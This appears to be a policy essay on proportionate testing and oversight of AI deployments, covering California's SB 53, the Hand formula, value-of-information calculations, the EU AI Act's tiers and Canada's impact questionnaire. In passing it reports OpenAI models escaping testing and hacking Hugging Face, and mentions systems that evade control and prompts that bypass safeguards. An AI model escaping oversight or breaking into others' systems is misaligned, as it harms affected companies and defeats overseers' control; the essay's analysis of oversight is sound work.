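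Recent events give this some support. OpenAI opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law after its models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The incident involved one of the best-funded developers in the world, but it is not evidence that small developers are safe.

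The objection is that a developer's low revenue doesn't make its model less dangerous. When the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups asked for changes to SB 53, they argued that it should focus on "model risk, not developer size". They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built highly capable models while still fairly small. Bommasani and colleagues had used the same example to caution against thresholds based on general properties of a developer, which can also cover huge companies that are only experimenting with AI. The legislature seems to have had doubts too. In the findings at the start of SB 53, it acknowledges that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and it calls for care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", a standard based on stakes rather than revenue.

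The computing threshold is closer to the source of the danger, but it is also an unreliable measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Models of this type improve when they use more computing power to answer, which a training threshold doesn't count. The Reason Foundation notes that training methods have often doubled in efficiency every 16 months. If that continued for four years, a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model with an eighth of the computing power and fall well below the threshold.

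SB 53 may also cover companies it wasn't meant to regulate. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, gives the example of Airbnb, which uses the Chinese model Qwen extensively. Because the law counts the computing power used for the original model and for any later training, Airbnb might legally become a large frontier developer if it adapted a large enough version of Qwen for customer service. Curl suggests limiting the definition to companies with a substantial AI development business. Ball and Ramakrishnan would set the threshold by a company's annual spending on AI research and development, which would probably exclude Airbnb but could miss a developer that builds a dangerous model on a small budget.

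The thresholds can change, though slowly. The California Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the definitions by January 1, 2027, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, and the legislature then has to decide whether to act. The European Commission can itself amend the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act, as the Center for Data Innovation points out.

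SB 53 would do little about the water agent. It regulates those who train models, so the utility has no duties under it as a deployer. An ordinary mistake with a valve also falls outside the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, which covers only help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes and cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and systems that evade control. A $2 billion disaster caused by such a mistake would still be excluded, even though it could meet the law's threshold of more than $1 billion in property damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

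Resources should count for less in AI oversight than in discovery, because a deployer can choose not to deploy, whereas a defendant cannot opt out of a lawsuit. A court that ignored a defendant's poverty could ruin the defendant over a weak claim. A utility that cannot afford to oversee a water agent can use it only for advice, with an engineer making each change, or wait for a cheaper product. Requiring the same checks of everyone does favour large firms, and the public may lose some useful products. A regulator can reduce that loss by paying for shared tests, or by giving small firms simpler forms and more time to complete them. On this view, SB 53's exemption for smaller developers is fairly easy to defend, since it mostly spares them disclosure, but an exemption from testing a water agent would be much harder to justify.

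### Past wrongs and possible ones

Discovery concerns an alleged past wrong. The plaintiff's complaint defines the case, and the judge can refuse requests unrelated to it. Nobody has filed a complaint against the water agent, so there is no similar basis for limiting a regulator's requests. The regulator could ask for tests of whether the agent would add too much chlorine, drain a reservoir, follow a hacker's instructions or fail in many other ways.

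Discovery also affects future conduct, so the contrast is weaker than it looks. *Discovery as Regulation*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, compares discovery in lawsuits that enforce public laws to a government agency's power to demand documents. In a 2005 case, Disney's shareholders challenged a $140 million payment to a departing executive. Discovery produced 9,000 pages of transcripts, and Disney won. What the documents revealed led Disney and other companies to reform how their boards worked, a benefit that is missed if discovery is judged only by its use in deciding that case. On this view, a judge should consider what discovery does for a whole industry, and a regulator of AI has to consider a similar question.

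These wider benefits are real but very hard to measure, as Stancil (2018) argues in *Discovery and the Social Benefits of Private Litigation*. A judge who counts them has no obvious place to stop, and neither does a regulator who counts every possible failure of an AI system. A written risk assessment can partly serve the purpose of a complaint by listing the failures that tests have to address. But the list will be incomplete, and a failure missing from the utility's list can still poison the water, whereas a judge can safely ignore a wrong that nobody has alleged. Some oversight, such as alarms for any unusual behaviour, therefore has to be open-ended.

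### Losses without a ceiling

A plaintiff who sues for $100,000 has told the judge roughly how much the defendant could lose, and Utah's caps on discovery depend on that amount. An AI deployment comes with no such figure, so someone at the utility has to estimate the cost of the worst accident, and the utility will have to do more oversight if the estimate is high. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't help, because it sets a minimum of $1 billion and no maximum.

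Lawsuits can also matter beyond the sum in dispute. *Discovery as Regulation* concludes that the amount in controversy may be irrelevant when a case enforces an important public law. It cites *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton*, a sexual harassment case worth less than $500,000, whose documents and testimony became the basis for widespread changes to workplace policies. Even so, the court can weigh those wider effects in addition to a sum it knows, while the utility's regulator has to start with a guess.

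Deployers can sometimes limit how much harm an AI system can do. The benefits office can stop the claims agent from deciding any claim above $1,000, and the utility can install a pump that is physically unable to deliver a dangerous dose. A regulator could reasonably require less testing of the AI model in return, because the limit holds whatever the model does, though someone still has to test the pump. An insurance policy with a $50 million limit is no substitute, because it caps what the insurer pays, not the damage.

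### The missing opponent

In a lawsuit, one side argues for more evidence, the other for less, and a judge with no stake in the result decides. The people an AI failure will harm do not know it in advance, so they cannot hire a lawyer to demand another test. Unless the law provides otherwise, the company that would pay for the test decides whether to run it.

When the claims agent wrongly refuses a claim, the claimant has a reason to appeal, and a hundred appeals about the same mistake would be hard to ignore. Claimants who are overpaid will probably keep quiet. With the water agent, nobody has a reason to complain until the disaster happens.

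A regulator, an auditor or an insurer could stand in for the missing opponent. Stancil points out that even in court, plaintiffs pursue their own interests, which match society's only by accident. A stand-in therefore only has to be better than having no opponent, or at most about as good as a self-interested plaintiff.

Regulators have the legal power to demand evidence but often lack the expertise to evaluate it. The Cato Institute considers existing government institutions poorly equipped to evaluate frontier AI risks. California's approach partly accepts this lack of expertise. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes a system in which companies design their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. ARI, an advocacy group, objects that no existing law requires those practices to be adequate. It adds that each of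 the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. If ARI is right, checking only whether companies keep their promises gives them a reason to promise less.

Auditors can supply the expertise, but the company usually pays them. California has passed laws to certify independent AI auditors, with a registry due to be fully operating by January 2029, according to de Boer in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. Certification would help more if the auditor did not depend on the company for its next contract. Insurers have a better incentive because they lose money when a system fails, but their losses stop at the policy's limit. Lawfare describes another option, an industry body whose rules would bind every frontier developer and which a government agency would supervise. The industry might end up controlling that body.

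None of these arrangements fully reproduces the separate courtroom roles of opponent and judge. A regulator who demands a test and then decides whether the demand is reasonable fills both. Companies can appeal to a court if the regulator asks for too much, but people who would benefit from more testing often have no one to appeal for them. Requiring the company to justify each refusal would be a partial remedy. Discovery already expects the responding party to detail its costs, and the case for requiring this is stronger when no opposing party can challenge them.

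### Mistakes that repeat

A judge who wrongly refuses a request for evidence mainly harms one party to one case, whereas a wrong decision not to test an AI system may affect every organisation that uses it. The Assembly committee warned in its September analysis that flaws in a few widely used models could make whole sectors vulnerable, including healthcare and finance. Using a different provider may not help much, because prompts that bypassed one model's safeguards also worked on many others in research cited by Bommasani and colleagues.

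Suppose 1,000 utilities use the same water agent, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster in a given month. If the disasters are independent, the chance that at least one occurs that month is about one in ten, and the combined expected loss is $200 million. If they share a cause, such as a faulty update, several cities could lose their water on the same day.

Deploying the same system many times also makes testing cheaper for each user. For example, a $1 million test might reduce the chance of disaster by 1% for a year. That reduction would be worth about $24,000 to one utility, so a regulator who considered each utility separately would never require the test. But it would be worth $24 million to all 1,000 utilities together, and the provider could run the test once at a cost of $1,000 per utility. Testing of the shared system should therefore be proportional to the possible losses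 across all its deployments. Each utility would still have to test its own pumps, permissions and alarms, because the provider's test cannot cover them.

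## When a test is worth its cost

A $1 million test that prevents $24 million in expected losses is an easy purchase. For harder cases, American negligence law has had a simple rule since 1947. In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. Hand compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). A party that skips a precaution is negligent if

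B < P × L

For the water agent, P × L is $200,000 a month, so the formula seems to require any precaution that costs less than that. This is correct only for a precaution that removes the whole expected loss. Most remove part of it, and an organisation can usually take them more or less far. Economists therefore prefer a marginal form, in which each further precaution has to earn its own cost:

extra burden < reduction in (P × L)

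Suppose the utility can rent a basic simulator for $50,000 a month, which would halve the agent's expected loss, or an elaborate one for $100,000, which would cut it by 60%. The elaborate simulator would prevent $120,000 in losses, more than its rent, but the extra $50,000 in rent would prevent only another $20,000. Under the marginal form, the utility therefore owes the public only the basic simulator.

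The burden B includes delay and lost usefulness as well as money. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) gives the example of speed limits, which make driving safer but less useful.

### Whether anyone can measure the burden

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, published in the digest of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Htin argues that B is largely undefined for AI. If a hospital uses AI to find tumours that doctors cannot see, a doctor cannot verify the result by eye, so B "effectively approaches infinity" and the formula stops working. Developers have a similar problem, because nobody can check a network with billions of parameters line by line. Courts then tend to reason backwards from the accident and conclude that someone must have been careless.

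The tumour example proves less than Htin suggests, because the hospital could order a biopsy, or follow up flagged patients for a year and count how many had cancer, and both have a price. Htin's point about courts is stronger, because courts have no agreed list of precautions to price, and it is easy to think of another precaution after an accident.

Htin would replace the vague burden with three duties. Deployers would have to design the reviewer's job around what people can do. Developers would have to show that they followed a recognised standard for managing risk. If they could not, a court would presume negligence after an unexplained harm. Both would have to monitor the system after release and report failures to a central database, which would help courts estimate P. B for a developer would then be the cost of complying with the standard.

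This would make B much easier to measure, but whoever writes the standard would then decide how much oversight is enough. A developer could follow a weak standard, skip a cheap and useful test, and still have a defence. The database would also be more useful for the claims agent, which makes a thousand errors a month, than for the water agent.

### Suitability, necessity and balancing

The Hand formula sets how careful a firm must be, while the proportionality test in European Union law limits what a regulator may demand. A measure must be suitable for its aim, it must be necessary, and its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies these three steps to the evaluations for serious risks that providers of the most advanced general-purpose models have had to carry out since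 August 2025. Several of its authors work for the EU's AI Office, which supervises those providers, but they write in a personal capacity.

A suitable test provides enough information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues ask whether a test resembles real conditions, can detect changes in a model's performance, is tied closely enough to the risk, and follows good measurement practice. A test can't detect changes in performance if every model passes it, or if it is so hard that no model makes any progress.

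A test is necessary if no other test is at least as effective and less burdensome. The burden includes the cost of developing and running the test, and intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of a model. The next step, balancing, is to decide whether the information from the test justifies its burden. Mougan and colleagues would weigh the burden against the provider's size and capacity at this step, but that allowance is hard to defend when outsiders bear the risk.

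They explain the steps with a graph of effectiveness against burden. Each testing method forms a curve, because evaluators can run the same method with more samples or better tools. Some points on these curves are wasteful, since another test is just as effective and less burdensome. The remaining points form a frontier, and balancing means choosing one of them.

Their example is a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three methods:

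| | What the model faces | Burden | What the result reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Code with planted flaws, and strong hints about where they are | Low | Failure is reassuring, but success is only a weak sign of danger |
| BountyBench | Tasks closer to a security expert's work | Higher, with several systems to set up | How far the model gets and where it fails |
| CyberGym | A larger and more varied set of flaws | Apparently the highest | The most reliable picture of the three |

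Each method contributes some points to the frontier, so a regulator cannot dismiss any of them as unnecessary. It could require HonestCyberEval first and the others only if the model did well, because a model that cannot exploit a flaw it has been shown is unlikely to manage a real attack.

The graph has no numbers on either axis. Mougan and colleagues accept that information has several dimensions, so one test may reveal more about how well a model finds flaws and another more about how well it exploits them. Choosing between such tests requires what they call a "normative judgment". Their framework is therefore better at eliminating wasteful tests than at deciding how much testing is enough.

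In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured something close to such a frontier. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of a model's internals the auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than access to the internals in estimating how differently a model treated two groups. Access to the internals was decisive in detecting a developer who had swapped in the model's answer to a different question. For detecting lies by language models, access to the first internal layer was crucial, and deeper access did not always help with new kinds of lie.

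An auditor who suspects the claims agent of discrimination may therefore be able to ask for more test cases instead of access to the provider's secrets, but this probably won't work for one who suspects the provider of tampering. The first two experiments used small classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves, so the trade-off between test cases and access may be quite different for a commercial system.

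### What a test result is worth

The EU's balancing step compares information with money, and decision theory can express both in dollars. The value of information is how much a test is expected to improve the outcome of a decision, so a result that could not change the decision is worth nothing.

Suppose a system has a 10% chance of being faulty. If the organisation deploys it, a sound system gains $1 million and a faulty one loses $5 million. Without any test, deployment is worth

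0.90 × $1 million − 0.10 × $5 million = $400,000

so the organisation would deploy. Now suppose a test catches 80% of faulty systems but also wrongly fails 5% of sound ones, and the organisation abandons any system that fails. There is an 85.5% chance that the system is sound and passes (0.90 × 0.95), and a 2% chance that it is faulty and passes (0.10 × 0.20). The expected result is

0.855 × $1 million − 0.02 × $5 million = $755,000

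The test is worth the difference, $355,000, and the organisation should run it if it costs less than that.

The organisation needs the 10% figure before it tests anything, just as Moss's judge needs p before seeing the evidence. If only 1% of such systems were faulty, the same test would be worth nothing. Most systems that failed it would be sound, and deploying one that failed would still be worthwhile on average, so the organisation would have no reason to act on the result.

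A second test of the same quality, with independent errors, raises the expected result by $37,250, to $792,250. That is about a tenth of what the first test added, because the first has already caught most of the faults. A third would lower the result by about $24,600, since it would prevent $16,000 in losses but reject sound systems worth $40,600. Anyone who applied the marginal form of the Hand formula here would correctly stop after the second test.

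### Three tests that are only worth running together

The marginal form gives the wrong answer if the fault would cost $500 million and everything else stays the same, including the organisation's rule of deploying only if the system passes every test.

| Number of tests | Chance of a fault after passing them all | Expected result of this plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 | −$49.1 million |
| 1 | 1 in 44 | −$9.1 million |
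| 2 | 1 in 204 | −$1.2 million |
| 3 | 1 in 966 | +$372,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 4,583 | +$653,000 |

Deployment pays only if the chance of a fault is below about 1 in 500. An organisation that has to bear the loss will therefore not deploy without testing, or even after the system passes one or two tests. One or two tests are worthless because they would not change the organisation's decision. Three tests are worth about $372,000.

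Suppose each test costs $100,000. A reviewer who considers them one at a time will reject the first because it cannot change the decision, reject the second for the same reason, and never reach the third. But the three together are worth buying. The organisation would stop at the first failure, so it would spend about $269,000 on average, for an average net gain of roughly $103,000.

If the organisation responds to this review by shelving the system, the public loses a modest benefit. The outcome is far worse if it deploys the system anyway, which it might do if other people would bear most of the $500 million. In that case even the first test is worth about $40 million to society, because it stops most of the faulty systems. A reviewer who rejects a test as disproportionate should therefore find out what the organisation will do without it.

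The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz published a general result of this kind in 1984. They proved that, under certain technical conditions, the first tiny amount of information adds nothing to the value of a decision. If information has a price, a little of it isn't worth buying, even when a lot would be. Their theorem concerns very small amounts, whereas each test in this example catches 80% of faults. But in both cases returns can rise before they fall, and the marginal form of the Hand formula implicitly relies on returns only falling.

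A regulator can avoid the mistake by judging the whole testing plan. It could set a target, such as less than a 1 in 500 chance of a fault, and ask for the least burdensome set of tests that could reach it. The step-by-step approach that Mougan and colleagues describe is compatible with this, since evaluators continue until they are confident enough. But someone has to decide beforehand how much confidence is enough, or each further test will again seem not worth running.

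All of these figures assume that the tests are independent, meaning that a fault that gets past one test is no more likely than any other fault to get past the next. Real tests often miss the same faults. For example, three simulators built from the same records will all omit a flood that those records lack. If the tests always missed the same faults, three passes would be no better than one, and the $372,000 would disappear.

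Even a small blind spot in testing can rule out deployment. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of being faulty, and no available test can catch one fault in fifty. The system then has a 0.2% chance of containing an undetectable fault, which carries an expected loss of $1 million. The 90% chance that the system is sound brings an expected gain of only $900,000. Deployment would not be justified however many tests the system passed, and the organisation would do better to look for a different kind of test or a way to limit the damage.

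### What testing and compliance cost in practice

Published estimates of compliance costs vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated in 2024 that complying with the EU's AI Act would cost about $600,000 at the start and $100,000 a year for each high-risk system, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites another estimate of up to €400,000 for some types of system. It also cites a 2021 estimate, made when the Act was still a draft, of up to 17% of a system's total cost.

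The claims agent would probably count as high-risk in the EU. If the office spread the German start-up cost over five years, it would pay about $220,000 a year. The agent's expected loss is $2.4 million a year, so compliance would pay for itself if it prevented one error in eleven. That seems achievable, and the office, unlike the utility, could soon check whether compliance was preventing that many errors.

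American estimates are less solid. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the free-market think tank AEI, asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate how many hours a firm would spend on California's risk assessment rule in the first year. The state's official estimate is 120 hours. Claude and Grok estimated 400 to 580, and ChatGPT 90 to 250. In AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, four language models estimated that a bill called AB 1018 would cost each firm $2 million to $6 million over ten years, or 4% to 12% of annual revenue for a company with sales of $5 million. Chatbots have no special knowledge of what compliance costs, and the wide ranges mostly suggest that nobody has measured it.

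The burden looks small compared with what the largest developers spend on building models. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that even the strictest version of the Act then under discussion would add between 0.07% and 1.34% to the total investment in a general-purpose model. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules, but it says it chose conservative assumptions, and training has become much more expensive since then. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars for training a frontier model in 2026, and projections of $1 billion to $3 billion for late 2027. Running the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's tests eight times would cost $320,000, or about 0.1% of the cost of a $300 million training programme.

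Outside scrutiny is smaller still. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems consisted of three researchers working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. Public supervision is also cheap by the industry's standards. A bill before the Bundestag puts the German federal regulator's annual cost of enforcing the AI Act at about €6.2 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or more than $100 million a day, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

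These comparisons show that large developers can afford more testing, but not that the testing would be worth its cost. The costs of small requirements can also add up. In American nuclear power, quality-assurance rules have added an estimated 23% to the cost of concrete and 41% to the cost of steel, according to *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*.

### Whether cheaper tests justify more testing

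Many tests of AI systems consist largely of running AI models, which is quickly getting cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) calculates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

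How fast the price of AI performance falls depends on what one measures. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a newly reached level of performance falls about 75-fold a year at first, but only about fivefold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates that range from about threefold a year on one mathematics benchmark to as much as 1,000-fold.

If each test of the earlier system, whose fault would cost $5 million, costs $100,000, the first test is worth buying but the second, which is worth only $37,250, is not. If the price falls 13-fold, to about $7,700, the second is well worth buying too. The proportionate number of tests then doubles to two, but together they cost about $15,000, far less than the single test did before.

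Spending on tests can also go up when they get cheaper. If tests for the system with the $500 million fault cost $200,000 each, no number of them would be worth buying, and a careful organisation would neither test nor deploy. If the price fell 13-fold, four tests would cost about $53,000 on average and be worth $653,000. Cheaper testing would then make it reasonable to deploy a system that had been too dangerous to consider, provided the tests were independent.

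The total price of a test rarely falls that fast, because people still have to design it and interpret the results. If the $100,000 test consisted of $60,000 in computing and $40,000 in staff time, a 13-fold fall in the price of computing would reduce the total only to about $44,600, and the second test would still not be worth buying.

The cost of a test also depends on which model is being tested. In April 2025, running a set of cybersecurity tasks called Cybench cost about $197 on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and $1.57 on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, according to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025). A developer that has just built its most powerful model has to test that model, and cannot save money by testing last year's instead. Cheap automated tests may all miss the same problems, especially if the same model writes all of them, so a hundred of them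 may be worth little more than one.

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* proposes that some rules should take effect only when AI can do most of the compliance work. In its example, a rule about models that could help someone engineer a pathogen would wait until an automated evaluation was available for $10,000 or less, with error rates of no more than 1%. The article acknowledges that the dangerous models might arrive before the cheap evaluation does, and that some costs would remain, such as those of human testers and mandatory waiting periods.

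Such a trigger would protect small firms from large bills and give software companies a reason to build the tools. But it would depend only on the burden, and proportionality depends just as much on what a test could prevent. A $10,000 limit would have excluded the $1 million test of the shared water agent, even though that test is well worth its cost.

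## Measuring stakes: risk tiers and impact scores

Governments judge the stakes of an AI deployment by signs that are easier to check than its expected loss. A regulator could in principle estimate that loss for every deployment and require the tests that are worth their cost, but with thousands of deployments this would take far too long, and many of the probabilities would be guesses. The European Union sorts AI systems mainly by use and gives each group a fixed set of duties. Canada's federal government has its departments fill in a questionnaire, adds up points for the answers, and ties the duties to the total.

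### The EU's four tiers

The European Commission usually describes the AI Act as having four tiers:

1. Banned practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour and then treating them unjustifiably badly.
2. High-risk systems. These are either safety parts of regulated products such as lifts, or systems for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits.
3. Systems with transparency duties. A chatbot's users, for example, must be able to tell that they are talking to a machine.
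4. Everything else, to which the Act adds very little.

The notes tool belongs in the bottom tier. The claims agent is high-risk, because the list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits.

The water agent is harder to classify. The list covers "safety components" in the supply of water, and the Act's definition includes parts whose failure endangers health. But a recital in the 2024 text describes the safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure or the public and aren't needed for it to function, such as water pressure monitors. A utility could argue that an agent running its pumps is ordinary operating equipment. If a court agreed, the deployment with the largest possible loss would be in the same tier as the notes tool.

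Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of their data, write technical documentation and build in logging. They must also give deployers instructions, make human oversight possible, and reach a suitable level of accuracy and security. They have to show that the system meets these requirements before selling it. If the claims agent and the water agent both count as high-risk, their providers have the same list of duties. The tier determines which kinds of oversight a provider must supply, but mostly doesn't specify how much of each.

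None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 or August 2027, according to the Council of the EU, but the technical standards for providers were late. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products. The Omnibus also allows some high-risk duties to be limited where product law already protects people equally well, according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Someone will have to judge whether the protection is equal for each product.

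The Act has a separate scheme for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. A model counts as posing "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold, or if the Commission designates it. Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce the serious risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties are already in force. They apply however the model is used, so they cover dangers that any list of uses would miss. But a provider testing a general-purpose model has no particular reason to check for dangers specific to one use, such as adding too much chlorine to a reservoir.

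### One agent, many uses

The AI Act has no legal category for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's legal position depends on where it operates, what it does to the outside world and whose rights it affects, and hardly at all on its internal workings. A customer service agent that answers questions and issues refunds is subject only to transparency duties, but it becomes high-risk if a company builds it into decisions about credit. An accounting agent can process invoices freely but becomes high-risk once it assesses a person's creditworthiness.

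Assigning a risk tier is manageable when each agent has one job. But a company might give a single agent access to its email, calendar and personnel files. An employee could then move from drafting a newsletter, which is in the bottom tier, to ranking job applicants, which is high-risk, just by typing a different request. The provider could treat the agent as high-risk for every purpose, which would burden many harmless uses, or forbid the high-risk uses in its instructions and hope that customers comply. A deployer that repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use takes over the provider's duties under the Act, even though it may know little about how the model was trained or tested.

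In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights objects to a similar shift. It found that large developers are far too free to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are badly placed to spot risks. The committee still wants a risk-based law for the UK, with a ban on the most dangerous uses.

Sorting agents by use can also miss what they have permission to do. In Nannini and colleagues' classification, an agent that writes and deploys code has transparency duties and may come under separate product-security law, but is not high-risk on that basis alone. Yet a coding agent that can change a water utility's control software could do as much damage as the water agent. Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected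 people. The inventory would show the coding agent's access to the control software, but it would go out of date whenever someone changed a permission.

As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts during use in ways that nobody can trace. If they are right, some agents will be unlawful in high-risk uses however much their providers spend on testing.

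### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's scheme also starts by sorting systems by use. It covers federal departments that use software to make or support administrative decisions about people or businesses. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes software that summarises a client's file for an officer who decides eligibility, but excludes software that summarises a news article for colleagues. A federal version of the claims agent would be covered, but the water agent would not, since it makes no administrative decisions about anyone.

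The department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and publishes the final result. In May 2026, Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of all points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
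| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |

Another 41 questions cover mitigation measures, such as consultations, audit trails and privacy safeguards, and are worth up to 77 points. A department that earns at least 80% of those points (62 or more) has its risk score reduced by 15%, while one that earns fewer gets no reduction.

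A Public Services and Procurement Canada system had a raw score of 54 and received 37 points for mitigation, so the deduction lowered its final score to 46. The 2024 edition of Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* set maximums of 126 points for risk and 46 for mitigation. The system's 37 points were just over the required 80%, and with one point less it would not have qualified for the deduction. The deduction made no practical difference, because 54 and 46 both fall in Level II.

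The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels. The duties in this table come from Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of amendments from November of that year:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Peer review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
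| Final decision | Software may make it | Software may make it | A human must make it | A human must make it |
| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head, the top official of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as in force in April 2024, was less strict than the draft at the lowest levels. It required no specific approval for Levels I and II and let software decide "without direct human involvement". The draft kept that permission but added that people must take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system. The government planned to publish the amended directive in late spring 2025. Its 2026 guidance confirms that peer review and human involvement still increase with the level, but cites different section numbers from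 the draft, so some details may have changed too.

### How far impact can raise a score

The impact questions cover rights, health, income, ecosystems, and how long an effect lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. They are worth slightly less than the questions about data. A system with the maximum for impact and nothing elsewhere would score

52 ÷ 169 = 31%

This is Level II, where software may make the final decision. Reaching Level III takes about 86 points, so at least 34 would have to come from the other areas.

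A low data score can also keep the total down. A system with the maximum score in every area except data, and zero there, would have 114 points, or 67%, and could not reach Level IV however much harm it might do. Giving data so much weight is defensible for systems used in decisions about benefits or visas, because they handle sensitive personal information and a leak is itself a harm. It would make little sense for the water agent, which works mainly with sensor readings.

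A real system would not score exactly 31%, because almost every department scores some points in the other areas. The published totals don't show how many points each answer carries, but completed assessments on older versions of the form give some idea. In one, answering that a decision has "little to no impact" on health earned one point, while connecting the system to other IT systems earned four. A system with grave effects on people might well use personal data from several sources and reach Level III that way. But the maximum impact score cannot lift a system above Level II by itself, and the published scoring rules have no override that lets one very serious answer set the level.

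The score also leaves out two parts of expected loss, the number of decisions and the error rate. Under the spring 2025 wording in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), departments state what proportion of their clients the system will affect, but not how many people or decisions. None of the risk questions requires an error rate. The claims agent would get the same score whether it made 100 decisions a month or 100,000, and whether it got 1% or 10% of them wrong.

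Ratings of the size of a harm also have an upper limit, since nothing ranks above "very high impact". If the questionnaire covered infrastructure, an agent that could cause a $50 million accident and one that could cause a $2 billion disaster might both get the top answer on health.

A change of wording in the 2025 version helps with rare disasters. Older versions had departments state what a decision's impact on health "will likely be". For the water agent, the correct answer would be little or none, because 99,999,999 actions in 100 million do no harm. The 2025 version concerns the impact that a decision "could have", which for this agent is very high. The draft directive still defines the four levels by what a decision "will likely have", so the two documents are inconsistent.

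Departments that don't know an answer have to choose the lowest-scoring option, so unknown risks are scored as low. A department that has never examined whether its errors are reversible can record the most favourable answer, while one that investigates and finds a problem gains points and perhaps extra duties. Requiring the highest-scoring option instead would give departments a reason to find out, though it would overstate the risk of some harmless systems until they did.

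### Evidence of misclassification

Nobody appears to publish a misclassification rate for either scheme. The EU's high-risk duties have not begun, so there is no enforcement record. The best evidence for Canada is anecdotal. Kaye (2024), in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, warns that scores can be wrong or misread and describes how the form's designers have repeatedly revised it.

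Two assessments from Canada's employment insurance programme, both published as Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, show how much a revision can matter. Each covers software that predicts whether recalculating a claim would change the claimant's benefit, so that the department can close the claims where it would not. The software scored 27 points in the earlier assessment, which placed it in Level II, but scored 30 points in the later one and was placed in Level I.

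The likely reason is that the maximum score had gone up. On the 126-point scale, 30 points is 24%. For 27 points to reach Level II, the older maximum cannot have been much more than 108. The earlier assessment triggered a peer review and a public notice, and the later one triggered neither. If the two systems were as alike as they seem, at least one got the wrong amount of scrutiny.

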